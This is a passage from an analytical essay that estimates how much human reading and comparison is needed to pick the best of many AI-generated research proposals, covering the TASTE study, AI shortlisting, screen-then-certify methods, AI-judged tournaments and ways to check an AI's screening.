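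Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 data sets from such exercises. They found that ten comparisons per piece of work are generally enough, and recommended aiming for a reliability of 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in quality rather than noise.

A reliability of 0.8 is good enough for ranking a class but not for identifying its best essay. It means the noise in each score has a quarter of the variance of true quality, or half the standard deviation. At that noise level, as before, the best of 100 essays outscores the runner-up only about 69% of the time, and to come first it must also outscore the other 98. The ten comparisons are spread evenly over all the essays, whereas a knockout soon stops comparing the weak ones.

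Reliability also depends on how much the work varies in quality. A class usually includes very good and very poor writers, so many pairs are easy to judge. If the same teachers compared only the top three essays from each class, which would be more like the sets in TASTE, reliability would fall even if they were just as careful.

### Minutes per judgement

In TASTE, each researcher had 90 minutes alone with five sets, or 15 proposals, and then 60 minutes to discuss them with a partner. Picking the best of three proposals means eliminating two, so the time per researcher works out as follows:

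| | Alone | Including discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Set of three proposals | 18 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Each proposal read | 6 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Each proposal eliminated | 9 minutes | 15 minutes |

Reading 280 words takes little more than a minute, so the researchers spent most of the six minutes thinking, scoring and writing comments. They gave each proposal three scores, and someone who only had to pick the better of two could work faster. At the same pace, comparing two unread proposals would take about 12 minutes, and comparing a new proposal with a familiar one about 6. Comparing two familiar proposals should be quicker, but TASTE doesn't measure this. The study's full schedule adds up to about 90 hours of researchers' time for 135 proposals, with 54 hours spent working alone and 36 in discussion.

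Discussion seems to have helped more than averaging. For strongly confident judgements, agreement with the other pair was 59% before discussion and 68% after it. Averaging the two partners' original scores, which takes no extra time, gave 57%. But each figure comes from only 44 to 70 comparisons, so differences of about ten points could be due to chance. The partners also had an extra hour to think about the proposals, and the study had no group that spent the hour alone.

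Crowd workers judging short passages are much faster. Yan paid them $2 for a task of 13 pairs, based on the expected time and the local minimum wage. If that wage was $12 an hour, the expected time was ten minutes per task, or about 46 seconds per pair. The passages were only a few sentences long and required no special knowledge, so comparing texts like research proposals would probably take at least this long.

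None of these studies varied the time per judgement to measure its effect on accuracy. Baig and colleagues had earlier collected some judgements of longer proposals, about 500 words each, without discussion or confidence ratings. Agreement was around 50%, and they concluded that the reviewers would have needed both more time and a discussion. They describe even reviews of up to 30 minutes as time-constrained. If careful reading lowers the error rate from 0.38 to 0.20, the number of comparisons needed falls to about a seventh under the sharp formula, so a person could spend almost seven times as long on each one without increasing the total time.

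## Whether a person's time suffices for large sets of AI proposals

The researchers in TASTE took six minutes per proposal when they worked alone. At that pace, a person who asks an AI system for 1,000 proposals needs 100 hours to read them once, plus time to compare them.

### One person working alone

The table gives the hours one person needs. The comparison columns use the sharp formula with δ = 0.05 and one minute per comparison.

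| Proposals | Reading each once | Comparing, p = 0.20 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.38 | p = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 6 | 9.1 | 42 | 62 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 60 | 91 | 425 | 616 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 909 | 4,250 | 6,160 |

The error rates of 0.20 and 0.38 correspond to the accuracies implied by TASTE, which are 80% for confident judgements after discussion and 62% for all judgements before discussion.

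One minute per comparison is realistic only if the person has already read both proposals and remembers them, so the total must include reading time. For 1,000 proposals at p = 0.25, the total is 191 hours, or almost five 40-hour weeks. In one 40-hour week, a person could find the best of about 250 proposals at p = 0.20, 210 at p = 0.25, or 76 at p = 0.38.

These totals are optimistic. Known procedures need a third to a half more comparisons than the formula gives. People also forget what they have read, and someone who has to reread the surviving proposals in each round of a bracket will read 1,000, then 500, then 250 and so on, which doubles the reading to about 200 hours. The formula also assumes that a repeated judgement gives new evidence, so extra hours won't help a person who repeats the same errors.

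Finding the exact best of 1,000 proposals takes at least 100 hours of reading, however the person chooses pairs, because any unread proposal might be the best. If any proposal in the top 1% is good enough, the person needs to read only the sample of 368, which takes 37 hours to read and about 41 to compare, even if the AI system has written a million.

### Letting an AI system read first

If an AI system scores all 1,000 proposals and passes the top 20 to the person, reading them takes two hours. At p = 0.25, the formula gives 109 comparisons, but a real bracket in which each match continues until one proposal leads by four takes about 148 on average. The person finishes in four to five hours instead of 191.

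But a good shortlist is harder to judge than 20 random proposals because the weak ones are gone. If quality follows a bell curve and the person's noise is as large as the spread of quality, the sum over rivals for the true top 20 of 1,000 is about 1.8 times what it would be if every margin were 0.25. So the person might need 190 comparisons instead of 109, which would still take only about three hours.

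The larger risk is that the AI drops the best proposal before the person sees it. If this happens with probability s, the search fails with probability at most s + δ. With s = 20% and δ = 5%, the limit is 25%. Reducing δ to 1% raises the formula's count from 109 comparisons to 168 but lowers the limit only to 21%, because the extra comparisons don't reduce s.

The size of s depends on the AI's accuracy. The next table assumes that quality follows a bell curve and that the AI gives each proposal one score with random error. Accuracy is how often these scores put two random proposals in the right order. The fourth column shows how many proposals the AI must pass to the person to have a 95% chance of including the best, and the last shows how long the person needs to read and compare them at p = 0.25.

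| AI's accuracy | Best is among the 20 kept | Quality of the best one kept | Must keep for 95% | Person's hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 2% | 1.9 | 950 | 181 |
| 60% | 13% | 2.5 | 720 | 137 |
| 75% | 62% | 3.1 | 145 | 28 |
| 85% | 94% | 3.2 | 22 | 4 |

Measured in standard deviations above the average, the quality of the best of 1,000 proposals is about 3.2. An AI with 60% accuracy is nearly useless for finding that exact proposal, but the best of the 20 it keeps is typically as good as the best of 100 random proposals. A person would need 19 hours to read and compare those 100, so even this weak screening saves about 15 hours if the person only wants a good proposal.

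The limit of s + δ holds even if the AI and the person make the same mistakes, provided δ is the person's actual failure probability on the shortlist they receive. Shared mistakes increase that probability. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 proposals have a flaw that neither the AI nor the person notices, and look exactly as good as the 50 best unflawed ones. About half of the shortlist will be flawed, and the person will choose a flawed proposal about half the time, no matter how many comparisons they make.

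Screening cut TASTE's proposals from 80 to three per question in two steps. The AI model wrote the proposals in batches of four, an AI grader rated them five times in shuffled order, and only the top proposal in each batch went through. If the two best proposals were in the same batch, one of them was eliminated immediately. An AI agent then chose three of the remaining 20, partly by how closely they resembled proposals by human researchers. Baig and colleagues judged that this raised the quality but made the proposals less novel. The researchers saw only 135 of the 3,600 proposals, so we can't tell from their scores how many good ones the screening removed.

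### Dividing the work in bits

The division of labour can be measured in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates. Picking one of 1,000 equally likely proposals takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. The AI contributes 5.6 bits by narrowing the 1,000 to 20, and the person contributes 4.3 by picking one of the 20. If the AI narrows 10,000 proposals to 20 instead, its share rises to 9 bits and the person's stays at 4.3.

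Measured in bits, the AI does a little over half the narrowing, but it removes 98% of the person's comparisons. This is because the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of proposals, while the number of bits grows only with its logarithm.

The 5.6 bits also assume that screening always keeps the best proposal. Discarding 980 proposals at random would shorten the list just as much but give no information about which one is best. If the best proposal survives 62% of the time, as in the row for 75% accuracy, the shortlist gives about 2.6 bits. At 60% accuracy, it gives 0.2 bits.

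### Keeping every proposal that could still be the best

Fixing the length of the shortlist at 20 is arbitrary. *Top-k on a Budget* (Oettershagen, 2026) analyses screen-then-certify, a method in which the length depends on how uncertain the AI's scores are. The AI scores each option several times, and the average becomes the centre of an interval that should contain the option's true value. The method drops an option if its whole interval lies below another option's, and an expert checks the rest.

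Suppose the best proposal is worth 90 points out of 100 and every interval extends 5 points either side of its centre. If the intervals are correct, the bottom of the best proposal's interval is at least 80. Any proposal still on the list must then have an interval that reaches at least 80, and since intervals are 10 points wide, it must be worth at least 70. The expert therefore checks only proposals within 20 points of the best, which is four times the interval's half-width.

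Oettershagen proved this limit for finding any number of top options, and also proved that, in the worst case, every method must check a number of options proportional to the number within one half-width of the cutoff. Neither limit depends directly on k, the number of options, but the expert's work grows with the number of near ties.

Near ties can also become more common as the number of proposals grows, but the increase is slow near the top of a bell curve. About 13 of 1,000 proposals lie within one standard deviation of the expected best, compared with about 22 of 10,000 and about 36 of 100,000. The increase was much faster in Oettershagen's simulations, which looked for the top 100 options and kept the density of near ties constant. The list for the expert grew from about 1,800 of 10,000 options to 53,000 of 300,000.

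An adaptive version does better by checking one option at a time. To find a single winner, it picks the option whose interval reaches highest and that option's strongest rival, and the expert checks whichever has the wider interval. It stops when the two intervals no longer overlap. In the same simulations, this needed about 200 checks for 10,000 options and 800 for 300,000. Giving the uncertain options a larger share of the AI's scores kept the number of checks near 100 throughout. In a test on real data, a slow, precise calculation took the expert's place. Finding the ten most useful of 100 training documents took 83.5 checks with the simple method and 29.4 with the best adaptive one.

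The expert in this model gives an exact value for each option. For an expert who sometimes errs, Oettershagen divides the failure probability between the two stages, which gives a sum like s + δ. Someone who can only compare pairs could run a bracket among the remaining options, and the number of comparisons would grow in proportion to the number of those options.

A more serious assumption is that the AI's scores are right on average and have independent errors. If each score has a random error of one standard deviation, about 285 scores per proposal are enough to make all 1,000 intervals valid at once with a half-width of a quarter of a standard deviation. An AI system could plausibly produce that many scores. But if it consistently overrates polished writing, extra scores narrow the interval around the wrong value and make the AI more likely to discard the best proposal.

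### Tournaments with an AI judge

The AI could also do the whole job, with no comparisons by the person. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, analysed a knockout in which a language model writes the candidate solutions to a problem and also judges the matches. Each solution is either correct or incorrect. Let g be the probability that a new solution is correct, and suppose that the model prefers the correct one in every mixed pair with a margin of at least Δ. With k candidates and n answers per match, the chance that an incorrect solution wins is at most

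(1 − g)^k + log₂ k × exp(−2nΔ²),

with log₂ k rounded up.

The first term is the chance that none of the k candidates is correct. The second covers the case where at least one is correct. We follow one correct candidate through its matches, switching to its opponent if it loses. If both candidates in a match are correct, a correct one advances whoever wins. If the opponent is incorrect, the correct candidate advances unless the majority of the n answers is wrong. This error can occur in only log₂ k rounds.

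Suppose one solution in 100 is correct and the judge prefers it to an incorrect one 60% of the time. With 1,024 candidates, 265 answers per match keep the failure probability to about 5%. That comes to about 271,000 comparisons, which would take a person over 4,500 hours at one minute each.

Chen and colleagues also proved that adding candidates is enough by itself, even with one answer per match, because the share of correct candidates rises in every round. But a weak judge needs a very large number of candidates. If one candidate in 100 is correct at the start, a judge that is right 75% of the time needs 16 rounds, or 65,536 candidates, to raise that share to 95%. A judge that is right 60% of the time needs hundreds of billions.

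The hard condition to meet is that the judge must beat chance on every pair of a correct and an incorrect solution. A high average accuracy isn't enough, because one incorrect solution that reliably beats the correct ones can win the tournament. Proposals raise a further difficulty, since their quality varies by degrees. If "correct" means being in the top 1%, the judge has to separate a proposal just above that line from one just below it, where the margin is close to zero. (Losing to a proposal just below the line would do little harm, but the theorem counts it as a failure.)

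Chen and colleagues tested the method with older models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The accuracy of a mixture of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 rose from 45% to 55% as the number of candidates increased to 64. On the questions where the models seemed to meet the theorem's conditions, it rose from 55% to 80%. The mixture did better than either model alone. Mixing can help when models are good at different questions. If one model is right 70% of the time on one question and guesses on another, and a second model does the reverse, a judge that draws half its answers from each is right 60% of the time on both.

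The benefit also varied by subject. On engineering questions, all three setups improved steadily with more candidates, while on philosophy questions the setup with only Llama 3.1 improved more than Qwen2.5 or the mixture. Chen and colleagues suggest that comparing two chains of reasoning helps a model find a mistake but doesn't give it knowledge it lacks. Judging research proposals probably requires both finding mistakes and knowing the subject.

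They also analysed a league, which ranks each candidate by its average win rate against random opponents. A league can tolerate a judge that is systematically wrong about some pairs, because one wrong verdict doesn't eliminate a candidate. It fails if an incorrect candidate has the highest average, which could happen with a polished but flawed proposal. In the tests, the league and the knockout had similar accuracy, and comparing each of 16 candidates with four or five others worked about as well as comparing all pairs.

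Researchers already use AI-judged tournaments to rank hypotheses. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that can explore thousands of research directions. One agent runs an "idea tournament" that compares pairs of hypotheses through simulated scientific debates. Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, as in chess, which goes up after a win and down after a loss. Other agents combine and refine the top-ranked hypotheses, which then return to the tournament. The scientist receives a final research proposal. Google's *Gemini for Science* offers researchers a version called Hypothesis Generation. Google DeepMind has tested the system with laboratories on problems such as liver fibrosis and antimicrobial resistance. Such tests can show that the final ideas are useful, but not whether the tournament passed over better ones.

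### How well AI systems judge research proposals

In the best available evidence, AI models are much less accurate than researchers at this task. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on TASTE's 92 pairs of proposals, and scores ranged from 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 60% for Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3 scored 59%, Claude Opus 5 scored 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48%, while the researchers scored 77%.

Even the 60% may be partly luck. Someone guessing on 92 independent pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95 times out of 100, and if 19 models guessed independently, the highest score would be about 60% on average. But Fable 5 improved from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum effort, which is a reason to think it wasn't just guessing. With the researchers' rubric and examples of their earlier judgements, Kimi K3 reached 66%, though this was the highest score among many combinations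 of models and instructions.

The researchers' preferences, which serve as the correct answers, are also sometimes wrong. If they are right 87% of the time, as the agreement rate implied, and the AI's errors are independent of the researchers', then a score of 60% means the AI is right about 64% of the time. But the pairs in TASTE exclude close cases, so accuracy on random pairs should be lower.

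Fable 5 may be less accurate when comparing answers to the same question, which is what a search for the best answer requires. In their online summary, Baig and colleagues report that it scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If this comes from the same test as the 60% figure, Fable 5 was right on only about four of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. If a judge really were right less than half the time on such pairs, its shortlist would be worse than a random one.

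Eighteen pairs is a small sample, and part of the models' weakness on them came from giving too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, which judges were instructed to ignore. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points. A person who wants the proposal to answer the question would have less reason to call the models' original preferences mistakes. Swapping the order of the proposals also changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points, so each pair needs judging in both orders.

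Readers of the summary objected that the comparison with people was unfair, because the researchers had discussed their judgements and the models hadn't. One pointed out that the models wrote little reasoning and couldn't search the web. Baig and colleagues replied that a reasoning model should be able to use extra thinking time more efficiently than by imitating a discussion, but acknowledged that better setups would probably raise the models' scores. The researchers' judgements before discussion were hardly more consistent than chance, so TASTE doesn't show that one person working alone would do better than an AI system.

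The results don't cover models released after Claude Opus 5, which came out in July 2026. Newer models also didn't always score higher on the benchmark. Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, scored 56%, five points more than Opus 5.

### When the goal is hard to describe

*Artificial Intelligence Clones* (Liang, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to doubt AI screening even when the AI can search without limit. In the model, each person is a point in a space whose dimensions are personality traits, and someone looking for a partner wants the person closest to them. They can meet a few people and choose the closest, or use a platform that compares AI imitations of everyone, including the searcher. Each imitation has a random error in every trait. Liang notes that the model also applies to hiring, and to buying a home when a family can describe its ideal only imperfectly.

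With one trait, the searcher is at 0 and everyone else is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The closest of m people is on average 1/(m + 1) away. If the imitations' errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, even an unlimited AI search finds someone about 0.113 away on average, because two imitations can match perfectly while the real people differ. The closest of eight people met in person is slightly nearer, at an average of 0.111.

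Liang proved that meeting some finite number of people always beats an unlimited AI search, and that two meetings are enough when people have enough traits. If proposals are as complex as people, reading two of them could be better than having an AI system choose from millions.

The actual distances make this result less striking. With 200 traits and the same error in each, the average distance is 0.9950 for a random person, 0.9925 for the better of two, and 0.9934 for the AI's choice. Neither method improves much on a random match, because almost everyone is close to the maximum distance of 1. The combined error in the imitations also grows with the number of traits, while the true distances cannot exceed that maximum. An AI system that judges a proposal as a whole might not accumulate errors this way.

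The person in Liang's model also never makes a mistake. With 200 traits, they would have to recognize the better of the two people at least 82% of the time to beat the AI, slightly more than the 80% implied for confident researchers in TASTE.

In the model, the searcher must also choose between the two methods, although they could let the platform suggest 20 people and then meet all 20. Liang shows that people with closer imitations tend to be closer themselves, so these 20 should on average be at least as good as 20 random people, and meeting them takes the same time.

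### Finding out whether the AI's screening works

A person could ask the AI how confident it is and check only the doubtful cases. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,586 questions about facts, long texts and deception, using GPT-5-mini and more than 420 online participants. The AI alone was right 68.9% of the time. Using confidence to choose between its answer and the participants' raised this only to 69.3%. The AI was about as confident when wrong as when right, and it was wrong while the people were right on only 8.9% of the questions. The participants weren't experts, and these questions had known answers, so people may well add more when judging proposals in their own field. But the result is a reason to be wary of using an AI's stated confidence to set the intervals for screen-then-certify.

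Xu and colleagues also tested something close to a shortlist. On 191 questions where the AI's confidence was low, they showed participants its two most likely answers with explanations. Participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the AI alone. They improved mainly by accepting correct suggestions and did not become significantly better at rejecting wrong ones.

The alternative is to measure the AI's errors in a pilot where a person and the AI judge the same items. In *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do this for a different task, deciding whether the share of good items in a large collection is above or below some level. They warn that high average agreement between the AI and people doesn't guarantee valid conclusions. Their method uses the pilot to estimate how the AI's reports relate to the truth, then sends an item to a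 person only when the extra information is worth the cost. In simulations, this cost up to 39% less than using only people or only AI, whichever was cheaper.

In a pilot on proposals, a person would need about 20 hours to judge 100 new pairs at TASTE's pace. If the person is right 80% of the time, an AI with 75% accuracy would agree with them on about 65% of the pairs, and one with 60% accuracy on about 56%. With 100 pairs, the standard error is about 5 points, so it would be easy to mistake one AI for the other. Four hundred pairs would usually be enough to tell them apart, but would take 80 hours, which is worthwhile only for someone who plans to use the same AI on many sets of similar proposals.

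A quicker check is to mix 20 random rejects into the shortlist of 20 without marking them, which adds about four hours of reading and comparing. Under the bell-curve assumptions, the best of the 40 is a reject about half the time if the AI is guessing, about 15% of the time if its accuracy is 60%, and less than 2% of the time if its accuracy is 75%. A person learns little from a single search unless a reject wins, but will gradually learn whether the screening is any good by repeating the check over several sets.
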